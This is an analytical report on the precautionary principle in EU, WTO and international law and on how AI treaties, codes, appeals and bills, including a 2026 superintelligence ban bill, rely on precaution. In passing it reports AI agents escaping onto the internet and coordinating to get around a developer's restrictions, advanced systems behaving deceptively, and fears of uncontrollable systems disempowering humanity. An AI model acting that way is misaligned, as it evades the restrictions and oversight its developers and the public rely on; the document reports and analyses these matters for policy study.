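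Officials also have to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. They may count things without a price, such as public acceptance, and should give health more weight than money. They may keep a measure in place as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept, but research has to continue and they have to review the measure as results come in. A measure may also make the producer responsible for supplying the evidence. EU law already does this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, and the Commission wants to decide case by case in other areas. The communication is not legislation, but EU courts check whether the institutions follow guidelines they have published.

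The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster and that only Pfizer produced. In December 1998 EU ministers banned it and three other antibiotics as growth promoters, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this would happen, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm about virginiamycin.

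Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, to annul the ban. The judges held that a government may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that no science supports, but they dismissed the case in September 2002. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), ministers may depart from their experts' advice after a careful and impartial examination of the evidence. Segnana (2002), in a case note for the *German Law Journal*, adds that their reasons must be comparable to that advice in scientific quality. He approves of the ruling because he thinks politicians should decide whether society accepts an uncertain risk.

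The Court of First Instance decided a twin case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the same day, and it shows how little direct evidence may be enough. Scientists had hardly studied the product, bacitracin zinc, but the judges let ministers rely on research into other antibiotics because resistance probably spreads in similar ways. Although the rule against hypothetical risk excludes guesses, it therefore allows arguments by analogy from products that scientists have studied.

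Alpharma also argued that the ban was disproportionate. The usual test for proportionality comes from the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), which concerned a ban on growth hormones for cattle. A prohibition must be appropriate and necessary. Lawmakers must choose the least onerous suitable measure, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

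The company warned that without the additive more animals would fall ill and need stronger antibiotics, which would make resistance worse. The judges looked at Sweden, which had banned these growth promoters in 1986. Animals there had significant health problems for about three years, but farmers then improved hygiene and used fewer antibiotics overall. The judges conceded that Swedish farming was less intensive than Danish or Dutch farming, but still upheld the ban, partly because farmers did not strictly need the additives and could still use four others. In farm policy, EU judges strike down only measures that are "manifestly inappropriate", so the ruling does not show that a ban was the best choice.

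In 2003 the Court of Justice applied the precautionary principle to a national government's temporary ban on foods made from genetically modified organisms. Dąbrowska's *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* describes this as the first case in which the court directly invoked the principle to decide when a member state may impose a provisional ban. The state must first assess the risk as fully as circumstances allow.

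### Trade law and provisional measures

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has stricter rules on evidence. Its Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers trade restrictions that protect people, animals or plants from pests, diseases and harmful substances in food and feed. Each member may choose its own level of protection, even one stricter than international standards imply. But it must base its measures on a risk assessment and may not restrict trade more than that level of protection requires.

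Article 5.7 makes an exception when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A government may then adopt a provisional measure based on the available information. To keep the measure in place, it has to seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. In the WTO's *Japan* (1999), a ruling on fruit imports, the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, held that a government has to meet all of these conditions.

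Japan required exporters to prove separately for each variety of fruit that their pest treatment worked. It lost the case because it had not gathered evidence on whether the varieties differed and had not reviewed the rule in about four years. A reasonable time for review depends on how hard the missing information is to obtain, and Japan could have obtained it fairly easily.

In 2003 Japan lost another case, this one over restrictions meant to keep out fire blight, a disease of apple trees. The Appellate Body found that long study of the disease had produced ample evidence for a risk assessment, and held that scientific uncertainty alone does not trigger Article 5.7. Under Principle 15, by contrast, any lack of full certainty is enough. Prevost (2005) concludes that such rulings confine precaution almost entirely to Article 5.7, whose conditions are "rigorous, yet realistic" and guard against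 protectionism.

The United States and Canada, which exported beef from treated cattle, complained to the WTO that the hormone ban upheld by the Court of Justice in 1990 broke these rules. The EU presented the ban as permanent, so it did not rely on Article 5.7. It argued that precaution was already a customary rule. In 1998 the Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was, calling the question important but abstract. It held that precaution could not in any case override the duty to base a ban on a risk assessment. The EU's studies dealt with the general cancer risk of hormones and hardly addressed residues in meat from treated cattle.

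The EU kept the ban, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs. In 2003 the EU adopted a new version that was permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed a panel's findings against the new version but did not decide whether it met Article 5.7.

*EC–Biotech* (2006) concerned delay rather than an open ban. Between 1999 and 2003 the EU approved no new genetically modified products, although it had a procedure for doing so. When the United States, Canada and Argentina complained, the EU replied that the science was still developing and that caution justified the wait. The WTO panel held that a regulator in doubt could refuse an application or grant approval for a limited time, but could not simply leave applicants without a decision.

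The panel also ruled against bans by six EU countries on products the EU had already approved. Those governments could not claim that the evidence was insufficient, because the EU's scientific committees had used that evidence to assess the same products. Like the Appellate Body in the hormones case, the panel declined to decide whether precaution was part of customary international law, because it could settle the dispute without doing so.

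The ban on Pfizer's antibiotic, virginiamycin, might have fared better. The EU's committee had said that nobody could make a full risk assessment of the drug without quantitative evidence of how resistance spreads, which is close to the situation that Article 5.7 describes.

### Four measures against one additive

Suppose a foreign firm sells a feed additive that makes farmed salmon grow faster. Wild cod gather around the salmon pens and eat pellets that drift out. In two of three laboratory studies, cod that ate the additive produced fewer fertile eggs. Nobody has found harm in the sea, and a field study would take three years. Nobody knows whether affected fish recover. Farmers can manage without the additive, at a higher cost. Customary law, EU law and the WTO agreement could all apply, because the feared harm is to wild animals and comes from a feed additive.

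A warning is the easiest measure to defend. The government could require a label telling farmers not to overfeed their salmon, which would cost the firm almost nothing. But some pellets will drift out however careful the farmers are, so a label may not protect the cod. If losing the cod stock would be serious harm, a government that issued only a warning could fall short of the duty Trouwborst describes, because its response would not be effective.

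A licence could let farmers use the additive if they fit nets that catch stray pellets, and could make the firm pay to monitor cod nearby. If the nets work, the licence would protect the cod nearly as well as a ban and cost farmers less, so it would be hard to argue that a ban is necessary. The government would also have to decide applications without undue delay, which the EU failed to do in *EC–Biotech*.

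A moratorium would forbid the additive until the results of the field study were available. It fits Article 5.7 well, because the evidence is too limited for a full assessment, the government has relied on the laboratory studies it has, and the field study would supply the missing information and prompt a review. The government would still have to explain why a licence was not enough, and could say, for instance, that nobody had tested the nets in rough water.

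A permanent ban based on the same evidence is the hardest to justify. During the three years of the study it would protect the cod no better than the moratorium, and afterwards it would remain in force even if the additive proved harmless. Article 5.7 does not cover it because it is not provisional, and the government has no risk assessment to support it under the ordinary rule. An EU court might be more lenient, since it looks only for manifest errors. If the study showed that the additive was making wild cod infertile and that no net caught enough pellets, a permanent ban would probably be lawful as a preventive measure rather than a precautionary one.

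Any of these measures would be vulnerable to legal challenge if the government let a domestic firm sell a similar additive without restriction. Even if the cod studies were strong, they would not help, because the complaint would be about unequal treatment.

The example also shows that a measure's legality can depend on review. If the government announced the moratorium but never started the field study, it would repeat Japan's mistake over the fruit. The Commission reads the WTO rules as not allowing budget constraints or political priorities to excuse excessive delay. Gehring and Cordonier Segger (2003), in *Precaution in World Trade Law*, value review because it stops inefficient industries from using precaution to disguise protection from foreign rivals.

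Review does not require a fixed expiry date. The Commission makes the duration of a measure depend mainly on scientific progress, so the cod moratorium could lawfully outlast the planned three years if storms wrecked the experiment. An automatic expiry date would put more pressure on officials, but it could also let the additive back on the market before anyone knew whether it was safe.

A provisional measure can also become permanent. The 1998 regulation on antibiotics described its bans as interim and obliged the EU to re-examine them. The EU never lifted them, and in 2006 it banned farmers from using any antibiotic as a growth promoter.

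### When a total ban is proportionate

The European Commission accepts that a total ban may be disproportionate in one case and "the sole possible response" in another. Courts have upheld several such bans. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of mad cow disease, which scientists had just linked to a fatal brain disease in people. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998. The ban was an emergency measure, and the EU had already begun to relax it that year, starting with beef from certified herds in Northern Ireland.

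The EU's ban on most kinds of oral tobacco has no end date. A manufacturer argued that its product was less harmful than cigarettes, but in 2018 the Court of Justice found the ban proportionate, according to Delhomme's *Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court of Justice*. Scientists agreed that oral tobacco was addictive but still disagreed about how harmful it was. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted France's ban on asbestos, because France wanted to stop asbestos-related disease altogether and safe-handling rules would have let some of it continue.

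In all these cases the evidence concerned a specific product that people were already using, and the government could explain why a milder measure would not reach its goal. The asbestos case was about prevention, since nobody doubted that asbestos kills. The antibiotics and beef cases come closest to a total ban based on uncertain harm, and in both the EU adopted the ban as a temporary measure.

### Does irreversible harm loosen the test?

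Supporters of stricter measures argue that wrongly imposing a ban is less serious than wrongly failing to impose one, because a government can lift an unnecessary ban but nobody can bring back an extinct fish species. They conclude that when the feared harm is permanent, a government should need less evidence to act and have more freedom to choose a ban. The World Charter for Nature similarly says that activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature "shall be avoided", while it allows activities that pose other significant risks if their expected benefits outweigh the potential damage.

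Judges have partly accepted the argument. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body said responsible governments commonly act with prudence where there is a risk of irreversible harm to health, and told panels to keep this in mind when judging whether the evidence is sufficient. In Alpharma's case, the judges rejected the company's proposal to phase out its antibiotic gradually because experts thought resistance was virtually irreversible and every extra year of use could therefore do damage that a later ban would not undo.

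One difficulty is defining "irreversible". Trouwborst, who favours strong precaution, admits that one can argue that everything is irreversible or that nothing is. He finds that states also use the word for damage that nature could repair only over several human generations. Permanent harm can also be trivial. Alpharma similarly argued that mad cow disease was fatal and incurable, while its own product risked only resistance to a medicine that doctors rarely used. The judges answered that doctors might need the medicine later, because researchers were considering it as a treatment for a resistant hospital infection.

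A ban can also do permanent harm, even if it is later lifted. If a moratorium delays a useful drug for five years, patients the drug would have saved may die. Trouwborst accepts that a precautionary measure should not replace one risk with another that is as large or larger, and the Commission's comparison of action with inaction serves the same purpose. If either course could cause grave and permanent loss, irreversibility alone does not determine which is more cautious.

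No court in these cases treated the gravity of the harm as a substitute for evidence. In the antibiotics cases, the judges who accepted that resistance was virtually irreversible still required ministers to have scientific support for any ban.

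## Which AI agreements and appeals rely on precaution?

Of twelve agreements, codes, bills and appeals that set or propose limits on AI, three mention precaution by name, and none of the three is binding. Several others use precautionary reasoning without the word. They treat uncertainty as a reason to stop, or call for developers to show that a system is safe before they build it.

The texts also differ in what they forbid. Some restrict uses of AI, such as scoring citizens, while others prohibit systems with certain capabilities, whoever uses them. Still others limit the scale of development, usually by capping the number of calculations used to train a system. Developers can count these calculations before they know what the system will be able to do.

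### Three texts that mention precaution

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots, with a code of conduct for engineers attached. Under the code, robotics research should follow "the precautionary principle", and engineers should anticipate how their results might affect safety. Unusually, the code covers research as well as products. The resolution was not legislation, and the code did not ban anything.

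UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states adopted in 2021, mentions precaution only in connection with the environment. It says governments should require evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards justify using it. Where nobody can provide this, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". The concern is mostly the energy and materials that AI consumes. The Recommendation also says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it bases this on human rights, not scientific doubt.

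The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to applying precaution to capabilities that do not yet exist. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and signing is voluntary. In its safety chapter, signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for risks that they cannot yet assess fully because data are lacking. They should therefore consider where research is heading as well as what current models can do. For example, if a company's latest model cannot break into a power grid's controls without help, but each new model has needed less help than the last, the company should start studying attacks on power grids now.

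Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code does not rule out any particular capability. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act.

### Binding law restricts uses

The AI Act (2024) does not mention the precautionary principle, although EU laws on food and chemicals do. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, social scoring, and reading the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions, so a laboratory may build a system that detects bored staff even though companies may not sell it to employers.

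The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, unless it convinces the European Commission that the model is an exception. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the model stays legal even if the developer fails to meet it.

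The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but does not require it to impose one. A government that came to distrust software for predicting crime would have to consider a ban, but could settle for audits. The treaty does not generally apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, and states do not have to apply it to national security. These exclusions matter for banning future capabilities because a dangerous new capability would probably be developed in a laboratory, perhaps for the military.

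The UN General Assembly has also focused on how AI is used. In March 2024 it adopted a US-sponsored resolution without a vote, calling on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. The resolution is not legally binding and does not mention precaution. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, but gave neither the power to ban anything.

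Two initiatives from November 2026 did not add a prohibition either. Al Jazeera reported that Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

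No treaty forbids building an AI system because of what it might be able to do. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, came closest to an agreement on AI in 2024, when their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this concerns a use of AI rather than its capabilities.

### Appeals that ask for proof of safety

Campaigners have gone much further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the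 pause, developers were to write safety rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, much more demanding than showing that a product is acceptably safe. The signatories added that confidence in a system's safety should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". This resembles Trouwborst's idea that a precautionary measure should match the gravity of the feared harm, except that here the evidence of safety has to grow with the danger. The laboratories did not pause as the signatories had asked.

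The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing a particular capability, superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea of such a ban to warnings by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

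The scientific condition reverses the burden of proof, so a company with a persuasive safety argument would still have to wait if experts remained divided. The condition about the public has little to do with precaution, because a population can reject a technology that every scientist considers safe. It is closer to Hawke's objection to Antarctic mining, which would have applied even to a perfectly clean mine.

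Two research and policy groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. Its more than 300 prominent signatories, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". By early December governments had not done so. The appeal never mentions precaution, but one signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, warns of "serious and potentially irreversible damages", which is close to the wording of Principle 15. The organisers also rely on evidence, saying that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively.

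The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Taken literally, this is stricter than a moratorium, because proof of safety would not lift it. Their ten examples are milder. Six concern uses, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four concern behaviours, and two of those would stop only the release or deployment of a system, for instance one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The other two would forbid the development of systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization" and of systems that nobody can shut down immediately if people lose control of them. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

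### Draft treaties against superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows what a binding ban on an AI capability might look like. States would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would also have to prevent activities that "materially advance" towards it, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI".

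This looks like precaution, but the parties treat only the date of the harm as uncertain. In the preamble they declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people", which treats the harm itself as established. A government that accepted the preamble would therefore be practising prevention against superintelligence itself, and precaution only in deciding how far in advance to stop. The uncertainty clause would not persuade a government that doubted the preamble.

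The draft would enforce the rule by limiting the size of training runs. States would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, though a new international agency could authorise larger ones for purposes such as medical technology. A university planning a run of 5 × 10²³ would have to report it to the agency beforehand, and could start if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. The drafters concede that their numbers are guesses.

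Anyone who broke these limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A company that had trained an oversized weather model could not defend itself by saying the model was meant for forecasting. This reverses the burden of proof more severely than any of the environmental cases, because it applies to the developer's aim as well as the system's safety.

A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict training and some research until development could continue safely. According to the paper, the agreement would work technically if states adopted it immediately, but the political will does not exist and new development methods could weaken it. The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which researchers at the Canadian think tank CIGI proposed in 2024, would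 follow the model of the climate treaties, with general commitments first and detailed protocols later, so any prohibition would depend on further negotiation.

### The American bill and its "precursors"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

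The permanent ban covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the forthcoming bill, had set a lower threshold. It would have included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

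The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations, ten times the limit in the treaty draft. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. The pause would end when an institution was ready, without anyone having to show that advanced AI was safe. The UN's 1969 seabed moratorium worked the same way. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The burden of proof would fall on them at that stage.

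The most precautionary part of the bill is its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), there are six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive humans, to hack into computers, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company that broke the rules could lose its right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

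Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do instead of harm they have done. It also points out that the sponsors say today's models can already hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories now have. These objections are in tension, because if current models have the traits, the sponsors are not legislating about hypothetical systems. The uncertainty is whether the traits lead to superintelligence, and banning existing products would cause far greater losses than banning something nobody has made. Anyone who defends the precursor list as proportionate has to justify those losses.

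Supporters of the bill argue both that the outcome of superintelligence is uncertain and that catastrophe is probable. In a statement supporting the bill, which Cappelletti quotes, an OpenAI researcher argued that superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should be "playing such games". A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

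Sen. Bernie Sanders mostly argues from recent events. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet in 2026 and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if a technology outgrew its safeguards, and similar commitments from Meta and Anthropic. These promises are precautionary because they require a developer to have safeguards in place before it continues, but the developer decides when they apply.

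An earlier bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, dealt only with scale. It would stop the building or upgrading of AI data centres "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The moratorium would end only if the new law expressly lifted it, whatever scientists had found in the meantime. British lawmakers have proposed their own ban on superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one supporter's warning that such a system would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The warning presents the danger as a fact, as does the preamble to the treaty draft.

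### Who has to prove what

| Text | What it would restrict | Who has to show what | Mentions precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament robotics code (2017) | Nothing outright; sets standards for research | Engineers anticipate safety effects | Yes |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Uses | Evidence that an application works or has adequate safeguards | Yes, on the environment |
| Open letter (2023) | Scale | Developers show safety beyond reasonable doubt | No |
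| EU AI Act (2024) | Uses | Regulators show that a practice is on the banned list | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Uses | Each state decides for itself | No |
| UN resolution (March 2024) | Uses | Not specified | No |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Models with unacceptable risks | Developers assess their own models | Yes |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) | Uses and some capabilities | Left to negotiators | No |
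| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | A capability | Scientists agree that it is safe, and the public accepts it | No |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A capability and scale | Developers obtain authorisation | No |
| Data centre bill (March 2026) | Scale | Nobody; Congress has to legislate | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Capabilities and scale | Companies seek approval; no proof lifts the permanent ban | No |

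Only the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention are binding law, and both restrict how AI is used. The texts that would prohibit a capability are all appeals, drafts or bills. Governments have therefore not yet agreed to anything that shows they accept precaution as a reason to stop anyone from developing AI. Scholars debate whether existing law already obliges them to do so.

The absence of the word "precaution" is, by itself, weak evidence that these texts don't rely on the idea. Campaigners seeking support in Washington have good reason to avoid a term that many Americans associate with European regulation, and the Madrid Protocol banned Antarctic mining without it. But the texts mostly don't cite Principle 15 or the seabed opinion either, and appeal instead to arms control treaties. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons,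 along with the Montreal Protocol on ozone, as proof that states can agree on prohibitions.

### Governments and groups that reject precaution

Some opponents of AI regulation explicitly attack precaution. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and said it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He blames it for the West's failure to build more nuclear power stations. His argument is about the benefits lost to safety rules, and like the critics of Bourguignon's maximal reading, he assumes a rule under which nothing may start until someone proves it harmless. The argument has much less force against a pause with a stated end, and hardly any against the code of practice.

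*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft American statute, proposes a three-year "national learning period" to "avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI that year, thinks courts can deal with much of the harm under ordinary liability law, but his draft would also require transparency from the developers of the most advanced systems. Germany's environment agency counts gathering information as a precautionary response, so by its definition Ball rejects early restrictions but accepts the mildest form of precaution.

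India's government made a similar choice in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025. Under the heading "Innovation over Restraint", the guidelines give responsible innovation priority over "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. That condition leaves room for restraint where the possible harm is grave, since other things would then not be equal.

The Trump administration objects mainly to international control. At the UN in September 2026, the president repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. On this view, the serious risk is that China develops superintelligence first, and a pause would make that more likely. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, also reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct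 the government to seek such an agreement.

That month the United States hosted the G20's technology ministers in North Carolina and urged them not to write new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). All the members agreed on the Carolina Principles, which favour existing rules for each sector and recommend new regulation only for novel matters (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)). The exception for novel matters could prove wide, because supporters of a superintelligence ban would say that it covers a machine that can outthink everyone.

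## Does the precautionary approach apply to AI at all?

Governments have not agreed to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they have a duty to act anyway. The three law professors, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, think existing international law already requires every state to reduce the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. Their argument has five steps:

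1. Experts disagree about whether AI could end human life, but enough of them are alarmed for it to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state for doing nothing.
3. The principle covers dangers to people as well as to the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones and ones that private companies create.
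5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

The first step is about evidence, and I assume for now that it holds. The other steps are about law, and the second and third are the weakest.

### Is precaution a general principle of law?

The International Court of Justice applies treaties, custom and "general principles of law". A standard example of a general principle is that whoever unlawfully causes damage must repair it. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) explains how to identify one. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that it adopted this text on 27 April 2026. The community of nations must have recognised the principle in one of two ways. The first requires a wide and representative comparison showing that national legal systems share the principle, which must also be compatible with the international system. The second requires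 nations to have recognised it as "intrinsic to the international legal system".

Precaution might pass the national test, but probably only as a rule about the environment. India's Supreme Court declared it part of Indian law in 1996, in a case about pollution from tanneries. France added it to its constitution in 2005 through a charter on the environment. Druzin and colleagues mostly cite treaties and textbooks instead of comparing national laws.

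The international test looks harder to pass, because states dealt with each other for centuries without precaution. Lawyers also dispute the test itself. One member of the International Law Commission urged more caution about principles that supposedly arise within the international system. The UAE Mission to the UN objected that such principles are hard to tell apart from custom, which at least has two clear elements: what states do and whether they accept it as law.

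"General principle" also has a looser meaning, a widely shared idea that helps lawyers interpret other rules. Druzin and colleagues first call precaution one of the general principles of international *environmental* law, and later a general principle of international law. Precaution qualifies in the looser sense, since the International Court of Justice used it in 2025 as a guide to states' climate duties. But because precaution in this sense only helps interpret other rules, it requires nothing of states on AI unless some other rule already covers AI.

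### Does it reach beyond the environment?

Principle 15 and the climate opinions are about the environment, but Druzin and colleagues argue that states have long applied precaution to health too. They cite the 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, and the WTO rule that allows provisional measures on food safety. In a 2002 case about slimming drugs, an EU court called precaution a general principle of EU law that protects health, consumer safety and the environment, although it annulled the European Commission's order to withdraw the drugs.

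They also point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development", and argue that it would be odd to protect rivers for people's sake but not to protect people directly. Concern for people explains why states cared about the environment, but it does not show that they meant the precautionary approach to cover every danger to people. Similarly, governments inspect restaurant kitchens to protect public health, but the kitchen rules do not apply to swimming pools.

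The health examples are better evidence, but they also count against the argument, because in each case states wrote a rule for a particular subject, and no binding agreement on AI contains a similar rule. Disaster law comes closer to a general rule. The International Law Commission's 2016 draft articles would oblige states to reduce the risk of natural and man-made disasters, but they are not a treaty.

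Druzin and colleagues acknowledge contrary authorities in their footnotes. Trouwborst, who thinks precaution is binding customary law, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. States could extend the principle by applying it more widely, but so far they have applied it to AI only in non-binding texts.

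Some dangers from AI would fall under Principle 15 without any extension. If an AI system helped someone design a fungus that killed forests, or ran a chemical plant so badly that it poisoned a river, the damage would be environmental. But if people lost control of a superintelligent system, the result would be hard to describe as environmental degradation.

### How far does the right to life go?

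The fourth step starts from the right to life, which hardly anyone disputes. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and regional treaties protect it, and it is also part of customary law. Human rights law does not generally bind companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from them. A government therefore cannot defend itself by saying that a private laboratory built the system.

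It is less clear how certain a threat must be before a state has to respond. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a killing that British police had failed to prevent, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Hardly any AI danger would meet that standard today. Druzin and colleagues argue that later authorities require less certainty. In its General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, tells states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies. The Committee also endorses the precautionary approach, though only in a passage about the environment. The European Court has held that states must regulate dangerous activities, such as waste sites and reservoirs near homes, before anything goes wrong.

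These authorities support a duty to act early, but mostly against hazards that people already understood. In the waste-site case, experts had warned Turkish officials about methane before it exploded and killed 39 people. Someone invoking the right to life to oppose an AI capability that nobody has built would have to show that the danger was reasonably foreseeable, without a similar accident to cite.

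The Committee's climate decisions also help less than they seem to. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), people from the Torres Strait Islands said that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered this future threat and found that Australia had breached other rights, but the majority found no breach of the right to life because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI. Druzin and colleagues would answer that AI is different because humanity may have only one chance to get it right, which is a good answer if a dangerous system could escape control before anyone had time to react.

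An AI disaster could kill people in many countries, and courts disagree about what a state owes to people outside its borders. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad caused by activities in their territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024, when it refused to let young people from Portugal sue more than 30 other states over their greenhouse gas emissions. A Portuguese family harmed by an AI system from France would face the same obstacle. This obstacle matters less for human extinction than for smaller disasters, since extinction would also kill everyone in the country that built the system. The argument also does not depend on whether people not yet born have rights, as long as the disaster could happen within the lifetime of people alive now.

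Human rights law comes closest to limiting development in the Human Rights Committee's passage on autonomous weapons. The Committee thinks that states should not develop or deploy weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it is established that their use would respect the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the state before the weapon exists. But the passage is in a general comment, which is not binding, and it is about weapons, not AI in general.

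Druzin and colleagues derive from these authorities a duty to regulate. States must assess the risks and pass laws on matters such as licensing, security and supervision, with some freedom to choose the means. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for others to work out, but they suggest that companies should not be able to put AI products on the market until people fully understand the potential adverse effects, because developers have most of the information. This would reverse the burden of proof, a change they concede does not yet have enough international support.

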